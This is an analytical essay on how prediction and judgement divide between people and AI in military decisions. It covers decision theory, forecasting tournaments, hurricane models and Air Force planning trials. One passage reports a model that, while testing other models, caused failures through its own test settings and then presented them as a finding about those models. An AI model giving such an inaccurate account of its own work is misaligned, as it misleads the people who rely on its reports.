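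Nobody can score weighing in this way. Investigators might establish that four civilians died and that the drone attacks stopped for a month, but they can't determine from those facts whether four deaths were too many. Walker and Smeddle define a successful decision as one that achieves the desired outcome, and they consider the argument that human and machine decisions should both be evaluated by their effects. But someone has to decide which outcomes are desirable before anyone can apply this test. Walker and Smeddle recognise part of the problem, writing that a decision acceptable by a machine's standards may have results that people find unacceptable. They cite the outcry over civilian deaths associated with Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify Hamas targets.

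Reviewers can still check a commander's weighing in other ways. If he accepted four expected deaths to destroy a minor target on Monday but refused two for a major one on Tuesday, he owes them an explanation. They can also compare his choices with the guidance he received. But these checks depend on standards that somebody has already set.

### Machines predict and people judge

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb base a theory of AI on a similar distinction. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgement as working out the payoffs of an action in each possible state of the world. Their "prediction" covers estimation and much of recognition, including image classification, and their "judgement" is weighing.

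In radiology, for example, software might estimate a two-thirds chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign and a one-third chance that it is malignant. Someone still has to decide how good or bad it would be to perform a biopsy, or do nothing, in each case. In an earlier account of the theory, in Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), a doctor weighs the treatments in light of the patient's age, lifestyle and family, and discusses how the patient feels about the risks. That example also involves authority, because the patient can refuse a treatment however well the doctor has weighed the options.

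In standard decision theory, a person chooses the action *x* with the highest expected value of *u*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* is the uncertain state of the world and *u* is the payoff. A prediction improves the probabilities for *θ*. Textbooks usually take *u* as known, but Agrawal and colleagues assume someone has to spend time working it out.

Their basic model has two actions. The safe one has a known payoff. In each state, the risky one's payoff is either higher or lower than that, but the decision-maker doesn't yet know which. Without further information, the safe action is the better choice. A perfect prediction has no value on its own in this model, because knowing the state doesn't help someone who doesn't know the risky action's payoff in that state. Prediction becomes useful once judgement is available, because the decision-maker can then think only about the state that will arise.

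Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are generally complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. They become substitutes when judgement is so quick and reliable that the person would work out the payoffs in both states even without a prediction, because prediction then mainly saves some of that work.

The soldier's choice can be set out in the same terms, with invented numbers. Software on his rifle sight gives an 80 per cent probability that the figure is a combatant about to fire and a 20 per cent probability that it is a harmless child. The payoffs are losses on an arbitrary scale.

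| | Combatant (80%) | Child (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | −100 | −20 |
| Hold fire | −50 | 0 | −40 |

With these payoffs, he should fire. If he sets the payoff for killing a child at −300 instead, firing has an expected payoff of −60 and he should hold fire, even though the prediction is the same. If *C* is the loss from killing a child and *M* the loss from sparing a combatant, he should fire only when the probability of a combatant exceeds *C*/(*C* + *M*). That threshold is about 67 per cent with the first set of payoffs and 86 per cent with the second. Experience over many encounters could show that the software's 80 per cent was too high, but not that −100 was too high a payoff for killing a child.

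The table also shows that better prediction does not always make judgement more valuable. If the software could identify the figure with certainty, both sets of payoffs would lead to firing at a combatant and sparing a child. The exact losses matter only when the identification is uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues make a related point about credit cards. A bank that knows a transaction is fraudulent refuses it, and has to compare the costs of different mistakes only when it is unsure.

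In the strike on the house, by contrast, the commander would still have to decide whether four civilian deaths were excessive even if he knew for certain that they would occur and that the drone attacks would stop. Better prediction therefore makes weighing less important when the only real difficulty is uncertainty about the facts, but not when every available action sacrifices something important.

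### The theory applied to war

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay apply the theory to armed forces and conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. They had set out the reasoning in a 2020 essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War*.

The argument has four premises. First, recent progress in AI is progress in prediction. Second, a decision also needs data, judgement and action. Third, when one product becomes cheaper, the products that people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Fourth, in war, data are often missing or unreliable and people disagree about aims, so commanders can rarely specify their judgements in advance. Cheaper prediction therefore increases the need for people who can decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and what to do with them.

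Goldfarb and Lindsay give people the advantage in only some kinds of work. Where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics and administration, they expect full automation. Where goals are clear but data are poor, automation is possible but dangerous, because a weapon may identify the wrong target with high confidence and attack it. They give people the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgements are difficult. Intelligence and operational planning fall in between, with plentiful data but difficult judgements. They recommend human-machine teaming for these tasks and cite the UK's 2018 note among their sources.

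They also expect enemies to adapt. If AI becomes good at solving one problem, an opponent will try to change the problem by using new tactics, corrupting the data or presenting targets that are more controversial to attack. If an enemy learned that a weapon never fired near children, it would have a reason to keep children near its guns. Someone would then have to recognise that the system's estimates no longer applied, even if they had been excellent before.

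Goldfarb and Lindsay also call this recognition "judgement", although their definition of the term covers only payoffs. Their question of who makes the judgements behind an AI system, and when, is partly about authority. Their theory distinguishes predicting from weighing more clearly than most defence writing does, but their argument for the human role depends on several meanings of "judgement". An article published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, adds that the line between machines that analyse and people who decide will increasingly blur.

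A larger weakness is the step from judgement to *human* judgement. Cheaper prediction may make weighing outcomes more valuable, just as cheaper bread makes butter more valuable, but that doesn't show that people will do the weighing. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only humans can judge, as they say in a footnote. If machines could also weigh outcomes, cheaper prediction might increase demand for machines that did it well.

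They even suggest that the hardest tasks may be easier to automate than people suppose. When nobody can predict the state of the world, it may not be worth thinking carefully about each possibility, and the best policy may be a default action, which a machine can easily follow. This is a problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay, who give people the advantage where data are sparse and judgement is difficult. But the argument depends on whether a good default exists. A bank can decline an unusual transaction at little cost, but a soldier who holds fire by default may get his comrades killed.

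The premise that AI progress is progress in prediction also needs more care than it did in 2019. It is still true of much of the underlying technique, because developers train language models to predict text. But when a model recommends a plan, that plan implies a trade-off of casualties against time and risk. An officer who accepts the plan also accepts the trade-off, even if nobody has stated it.

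### Predicting how a commander would choose

A critic of the theory can also argue that how a person weighs outcomes can itself be predicted. Suppose the soldier in the table would fire at a 70 per cent probability that the person is a combatant, but not at 60 per cent. His choices imply that he considers killing a child between 1.5 and about 2.3 times as bad as sparing a combatant. Software could gather many such choices from an experienced commander, infer the weights that best explain them, and apply those weights to a new case.

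Developers of language models now routinely collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a model to predict which answer they would prefer. It is therefore no longer safe to assume, as Agrawal and colleagues did in 2019, that an AI has no way to work out people's payoffs outside rudimentary experiments in closed environments. Commanders' decisions about civilian casualties are rarer and more serious, so the same method may not work for them. But Agrawal and colleagues accepted that programmers could encode some human judgement in machines, and expected that better prediction might create more opportunities to study people's judgements and program them.

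If this worked, the machine might apply a commander's weights more steadily than the commander, who will be tired on some days and angry on others. Reviewers could score the machine on how often it matched the choices the commander made when rested and well informed. Part of weighing would then become a kind of estimation of what a particular person would choose.

The prediction would still not establish that his weights were right. Another commander might consider killing a child ten times as bad as sparing a combatant, and if a system were trained on both commanders' choices, someone would have to decide whose counted or whether to average them. Predicting a preference also would not entitle the system to set it. A staff officer who has worked for a general for years may know which strikes she will approve, but he cannot sign the orders for her. She also keeps the right to change her mind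 after a strike kills more people than she expected, even if her earlier choices suggest she would approve the next one.

This reply protects her authority, but it doesn't show that she has to weigh every case herself. She can set the weights and let a machine apply them, as she might give rules of engagement to a subordinate. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that where people can specify their judgements precisely enough, one act of judgement can govern many automated decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than anyone could react. The ministry holds that people can keep control of such a system without supervising each shot, in some cases by setting limits on how it operates.

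The comparison premise, that people are better at judgement and will remain so, therefore concerns estimation, recognition and weighing. Researchers can test the first two by giving people and machines the same cases and checking their answers. They can test weighing only after someone has chosen a standard, such as consistency or agreement with a commander's considered choices. If machines did better by that standard, skill would no longer be a reason for people to weigh each case themselves, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

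The premise cannot establish who has authority, because skill can be a reason to give someone authority but does not itself confer it. A captain who plans better than his colonel does not gain the right to command the regiment, and neither would software that outperformed them both. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) bases its policy on meaningful human control, and therefore on human responsibility and accountability.

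## How well machines now estimate and read context

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence listed predicting what people will do among the things algorithms do less well. Forecasting tournaments still supported that view in mid-2025, but by the end of 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting political and economic events about as well as the best people recruited to compete with them. The evidence on recognising situations and weighing outcomes is patchier, and more of it favours people.

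### Forecasting against professionals

Metaculus, an online platform where people put probabilities on future events, runs a recurring tournament for AI bots and compares the best of them with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring round of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions on subjects from geopolitics to health. Two typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

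Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. It combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scored the two teams against each other. The scores use the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, trailing by 20 points is like giving the true outcome 57 per cent when the other team gave it 70, and trailing by one point is like giving it 69.

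Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest round and the earlier ones.

| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

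The bots did not visibly gain on the Pros in the first four rounds, then closed nearly the whole gap in under a year. The two 2026 results don't prove that the bots and the Pros are equal. In spring the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better or a little worse. In summer the Pros' lead was tiny compared with how much the scores varied from question to question.

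The best individual human forecasters also outperformed the bots. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. Most bots are much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots entered in summer trailed the Pros by about 12 points. A headquarters that bought a forecasting system without checking its record could easily get a weak one.

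These scores measure whole systems, and the language model is only one part. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use much the same simple prompt. Each bot receives a news summary and has to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to. A bot of this kind, built on OpenAI's o1, won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten, and only the best, built on GPT-5.1, reached the top twenty. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services at once and combined repeated forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken the models in Metaculus's spring bots, so the spring results are already out of date as a measure of what a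 simple prompt can do.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes it as about fifty questions on matters such as elections and a possible American attack on Iran. In the spring, people took the first two places and an AI came third. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had since won for the first time.

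De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five AI systems in the top ten in late August, a result that is harder to attribute to luck than one win over fifty questions. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting systems, so he has an interest in the answer.

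### Objections to the claim of parity

ForecastBench, a second long-running comparison, gives a similar result but has more problems. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the score comes from dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and a database of armed conflict. The other half comes from market questions, taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

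In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. A test for a difference between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is very weak evidence of a gap. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so those two may well still be behind.

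The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are therefore being compared with past human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection has little force against the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same months.

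Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions have been settled, mostly dataset questions and short-range ones. This matters for defence because forecasting next week's count of violent incidents from a long series of earlier counts has little in common with judging whether an enemy will still be fighting in a year.

The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement because many concern novel, one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions. But every forecaster sees the current market price, which sums up what many other people think. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any forecaster had beaten that price. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough settled market questions had scored worse than the price.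 None had reliably beaten it. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. Both may be skilled, but a forecaster could do nearly as well by copying the price. There is no market price to copy for a question such as whether a particular brigade will withdraw tonight.

Some stories point the other way. One founder told Alexander, who believes him, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But traders have more freedom than ForecastBench entrants to choose their questions, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

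Some older claims of parity deserve less weight than the evidence above because researchers tested the models on events that had already happened. Information about the outcome can leak into such a test through the model's training or its searches, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust the results. Live tournaments avoid this problem because the outcomes are not yet known.

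The evidence is strong enough to drop the claim that people are generally better at estimation. The best systems now forecast as well as a small, carefully chosen group of people on well-defined questions about public events over the following weeks or months. These tournaments did not compare ordinary staff officers with the bots, but given how overconfident Friedman found national security officials to be, officers would have to be unusually good forecasters to match them.

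### Hurricane tracks

Weather forecasts are easier to check than political ones because a storm's path is known afterwards. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, compared forecasts for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. He measured the average distance between each storm's forecast and actual positions. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the broadcaster Local 10, reports that Google DeepMind's model beat every other publicly available model. It also beat the Center's official forecast, by up to 30 per cent at five days.

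This was the model's second good year. In the 2025 Atlantic season it came first and the official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement of about a day. The National Hurricane Center's forecasters consult computer models, including this one, before issuing a forecast, so the model outperformed experts who already had machine help.

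Its lead did not extend to storm strength, where it was about level with the official forecast. The most accurate guide to strength was an older kind of software that blends several models and corrects their known errors. In 2025 an AI model from the European forecasting centre predicted tracks very well but was worse on strength than simply relying on past averages. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third when they applied it to the previous season's storms. Someone who had checked only the model's track forecasts would have trusted its strength forecasts too. A defence buyer could make the same mistake with software that predicts both where an enemy unit will go and how hard it will fight.

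Lowry thinks human forecasters still add steadiness. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, while the Center moves its forecast gradually until it is sure a change is real. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, its expected track shifted well to the east. DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its track jumped about far more than the official forecast, and Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

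The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials use them to decide on evacuations and find it hard to act on a forecast that keeps changing. Deciding how much accuracy to give up means weighing the risk of a late warning, which may lead to deaths, against the risk of repeated reversals, which may cost money and persuade people to ignore the next warning. Franklin's average errors don't measure these harms. Software could also smooth its forecasts once somebody had decided how much steadiness was worth, so the example shows that people can weigh these risks usefully, but not that a machine would do it worse.

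### Recognising what matters

Machines have a weaker record on work where they have to find the question themselves than on forecasting, where people have already done much of that work. Before a machine forecasts whether a company will list its shares, somebody has noticed the possibility, decided that it is worth asking about, set a date and written down what would count as a yes. A soldier who finds a small figure with a rifle has to recognise what matters without that help.

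Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, graded models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, by the standard it expects of its employees. The tasks required the models to gather context and use tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, which is still a failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of their work.

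The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had mistaken a fault in its own test for a limit on the models' abilities, much as an intelligence analyst might report that an enemy had gone silent when the receiver was broken.

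Newer models did better, but none of the six that Hong (2026) tested in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the key findings.

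The models also ranked their own work above better work by people. This is some of the more direct evidence on weighing, because the models had to compare finished pieces against a standard Epoch had already set. A commander could not safely let such a model choose between its own plan and one from his staff.

Epoch's test is limited because it judges work by one organisation's standard, which its employees have had time to learn. When Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart and an Epoch designer produced a clean one, part of the difference may have been the designer's familiarity with the house style, though the model had received many examples of it. A capable officer new to a headquarters would also have work sent back in the first week. Unfamiliarity with Epoch's standard doesn't explain the misread experiment, however, which would have been wrong in any organisation.

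The division of labour is also changing. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that results like these reflect a general pattern, a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and what it can do on open-ended ones. In early tests, they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They expect models to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests.

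Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, quantify the same result. They took a recent human-invented technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked AI agents that had never seen it to discover something as good. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. Success was easy to measure, so the agents' difficulty lay in finding a promising idea among the many they could try.

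Much of a military staff's work is open-ended in this way, because a planning team has to work out for itself which questions will decide a campaign. If the gap is real and lasting, the comparison premise still holds, but more narrowly than the Ministry stated it. People would be better than machines at deciding what the problem is, even if they are no better at estimating the answer.

The gap between how well machines do scorable and unscorable work may not last. Developers can train a system to improve at anything they can score, so the gap may partly reflect where they have been able to train. Political forecasting once seemed to depend on experience and feel, but it can be scored, and the bots went from 20 points behind the Pros to about level within a year. Epoch has now described a good research plan in enough detail to grade one, which gives developers another kind of work to aim at.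 However, a written standard never covers everything a good supervisor would notice, and a system trained to meet it may learn only what is written down.

People's ability to read context is also easy to overrate. When nobody can check whether a reading of a situation was right, that includes the human reading. An officer may be known for seeing what matters because he does see it, or because nobody has tested his confident accounts.

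### Under the conditions of war

Forecasting is harder in war than in forecasting tournaments or storm seasons because information is much scarcer, far more people are trying to mislead forecasters, and forecasters wait much longer to learn the outcome. Whether these conditions hurt machines more than people is an open question.

Missing data probably reduces the machines' advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models are especially suited to dataset questions, which involve looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before. Metaculus found a similar pattern in spring 2026. The bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on questions that asked for a number but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, so this is only a hint. If the pattern holds, a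 system that has done well on published statistics should lose some of its lead when the enemy publishes none.

Deception is a bigger unknown, because forecasting storms or Tesla's deliveries, which the company has to report, doesn't test how well a bot copes with an enemy who hides or fakes information. The strongest bots collect news automatically, and an enemy who knew their sources could plant stories there. Commanders have also fallen for false radio traffic and dummy tanks. But an enemy may be able to test a trick repeatedly on a copy of a commercial model until it works, which he can't do with a general. If every headquarters used the same model, one trick might also fool them all at once, whereas a group of officers might include a sceptic.

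Rare events make it hard to tell which forecasters are good. Suppose a staff asks fifty separate questions, each about a disaster with a true probability of 1 per cent. There is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the fifty happens. In that case, a forecaster who called every one impossible would have the best score, ahead of one who gave the correct 1 per cent each time. Both machines and human officers can build a good record this way and then fail when it matters most. Metaculus's bots are instructed to give extra weight to the status quo, which is good advice for most questions but not just before an invasion.

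Feedback in war is slow, and some of it never comes. A commander choosing between plans wants to know what will happen if he attacks from the north and what will happen if he waits, which forecasters call conditional questions. Alexander lists these among the tasks that AI systems have yet to show they can do as well as ordinary forecasts. People also lack feedback, and an officer may spend a whole career without seeing a war of the kind he has to plan for.

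None of these conditions therefore counts against machines by itself. Defence writers often compare a machine working from poor data with an experienced commander at his best, which is unfair. It is also unfair to compare a system that has good data with a tired officer who has none. Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. A headquarters that needs an answer within the hour has to compare the machine with whoever is on duty instead.

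The Ministry could run a fairer test with its existing exercises, whose designers already know the answers. They could give the same reports, at the same moments, to experienced officers and to a system, each working alone, with some reports missing and others planted. To test recognition, each would describe the situation before seeing a list of possibilities. Each would then assign probabilities to what would happen next, which would test estimation. The script would have to be new and secret, since a model might otherwise have been trained on it and an officer might remember it from staff college.

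## How well machines now plan military operations

In 2025 the US Air Force ran trials that came fairly close to this kind of test, and British operators took part in the third. The best software drafted plans much faster than people did, and far more of its plans would have worked. But language models do much less well at the step before drafting, in which a staff works out what the problem is.

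### The steps of planning

Suppose a brigade receives an order to hold a bridge for three days so that civilians can leave a town. Its staff, the officers who prepare decisions for the commander, begin with mission analysis. *MA-Bench*, a test of planning by language models (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), describes this as stating the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The staff list the brigade's tasks, including implied ones such as clearing mines from the approach road. They separate what they know from what they assume, perhaps that the river is too high to wade. They note what the brigade must and must not do, what could go wrong and what the commander still needs to know, then restate the mission in one sentence. Anything they miss carries into every later step.

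Next the staff draft courses of action, each describing which forces do what, where and when to meet the objective. In one, troops might defend the bridge from the near bank, and in another they might cross and hold the ridge beyond it. The staff compare the options, the commander chooses one, and the staff turn it into orders.

The UK Ministry of Defence has not assigned these steps individually to people or machines, so the last column below is an inference from what it wrote in 2018 and 2025.

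| Step | What happens | Who does it under the UK division |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the mission | The staff work out tasks, limits, assumptions and risks | People, because it depends on context, with some help from AI by 2025 |
| Draft courses of action | The staff work out several ways to meet the objective | People, with software proposing some of the conditions the force must bring about |
| Compare them | The staff play each option against the enemy's likely responses | Software models the responses and people weigh the results |
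| Choose | The commander picks an option and accepts its risks | People |
| Issue orders | The staff write instructions, timings and routes for each unit | Machines can do much of the routine work, but a person answers for the result |

### The Air Force trials of 2025

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software teams had a week or two in Las Vegas to build a tool for one part of an air battle manager's job, which is to direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

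The first trial, in April 2025, dealt with which actions a force could and should take towards a particular unit or object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without machine help, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with a similar error rate. Because everyone used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it would hardly explain a sevenfold increase in speed by itself.

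The task in the second trial, in July, was to match weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the trials, gave a more guarded account in September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said some of the software's options were not viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan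 to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, which would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the weapon. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better, but he thought people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The two accounts are compatible, because software that is only as accurate as people will produce unusable plans at about the same rate, but it will produce more plans. The Department of War mentions a case where one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. If 30 per cent of 300 options for a single problem are invalid, a battle manager has to find 90 bad plans, and checking all 300 for one minute each would take five hours.

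Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part in the third trial, in September 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software. This time the task was to draft whole courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists some of the problems: planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. People and software received the same twenty or so pages of documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and the people had an hour to work.

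Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports initial results in which 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent of people's. The software could produce options in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged the plans itself. According to Richards and Arrington (2026) in *The Machine Staff*, the test was essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces.

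### How fair the comparison was

The 97 per cent figure is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for people in general. Selecting the best tool after scoring tends to overstate its ability. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80 per cent and the judges marked twenty options from each, luck alone would usually give the best one a score of 90 per cent or more. Luck could not plausibly raise a tool's score from 48 per cent to 97, so the best tool probably was better than the average operator at this task. But Henley's account does not give the other tools' scores, the number of options judged, or the score of the best human team.

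The Air Force also had an interest in a good result, since the trials are part of its own programme to modernise command and control. Nothing in its account indicates that the judges marked the plans without knowing who had written them. Its figures are also slightly inconsistent, because cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent, the largest saving it reports, leaves nearly two minutes, not the reported time of less than one. Viability, however, is harder to inflate than most measures of a plan, because anyone can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to return.

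The human planners worked at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare in the problems, and one was a junior airman with two years' training. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the software did not. Specialists working on familiar problems with their own equipment would probably have done better than 48 per cent.

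This excuse raises a problem for the UK division of labour, however. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence expected people to do better than software on unfamiliar problems, but in the third trial people failed on such problems about half the time.

The trial does not refute the Ministry's view, because the problems were less new to the winning software than they looked. The company that made it had already put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something the program could use. Much of what the Ministry called context went into this work. The time of under a minute excludes the preparation, which somebody or something in a real headquarters would have to redo whenever new reports arrived. Richards and Arrington conclude that machines can weigh competing constraints and quickly produce usable options once somebody has prepared the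 problem for them.

Weather, which made the plan in Claude's example a bad one, was also largely missing. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that the tools had learned not to aim infrared weapons through cloud.

A viable plan can still be a bad one. For example, sending the whole squadron to destroy one truck is viable if there is enough fuel. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. In the Air Force's model of battle management, drafting courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

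Even with these allowances, the trial is hard to reconcile with the argument that people should draft the options because they are better at it. Part of the explanation is that drafting to this standard is largely calculation, which staff officers had been doing as part of a job usually called judgement. The software had to fit fuel, routes, timings and supporting aircraft together, which is close to the deterministic work that the Ministry gave to machines in 2018.

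### Checking plans and the claim of 36 per cent

If half the options from a hurried team would not work, software might help as much by checking human plans as by writing its own. The published DASH results include no test of this. Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025, is partly an attempt to build such a checker. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Scale AI won the prototype contract, with Anduril and Microsoft supplying other software, and that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would receive the system first. Thunderforge's AI agents criticise war plans from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have neglected, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

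Defense One (2025) reports that Indo-Pacific Command used existing AI tools in the first half of its Pacific Sentry exercise in April 2025 and planned to add Thunderforge in the next phase. In June the command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise.

By October 2026 promotional material for Thunderforge claimed that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary on the site Newsroom America, attributes this to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". The same figure is in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an eBook. Neither page states how many teams took part, what they analysed or who judged the quality, and it is unclear whether the teams were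 using Thunderforge.

The test may be sound, but the figure deserves little weight until somebody publishes the method. It would also measure something different from the DASH comparison. Teams with AI may finish sooner than teams without it even if the software is worse than people at every part of the analysis except typing.

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a small experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College, in which fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way while two others built AI agents to do it, using Palantir software. The fourteen took about five hours. The pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents, so they used four person-hours rather than roughly 70.

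The two authors, an instructor and a student at the college, thought the AI's statements of the problem and the mission were clearer than the human ones. The agents could not draw maps or diagrams, and their brief left out risk assessments, which the authors attributed to gaps in the instructions. Overall, they rated the AI brief as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding the slides that relied on graphics.

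Those percentages are difficult to interpret. A score of 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human brief, so the AI would lose marks for any improvement as well as for any mistake. The paper reports no independent marking, and one exercise can't show how often the agents would miss something important. The agents also ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, a model well behind those of late 2026. Even so, the saving in labour is large enough to be believable, and it came in the step that depends most on context.

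### What language models miss in mission analysis

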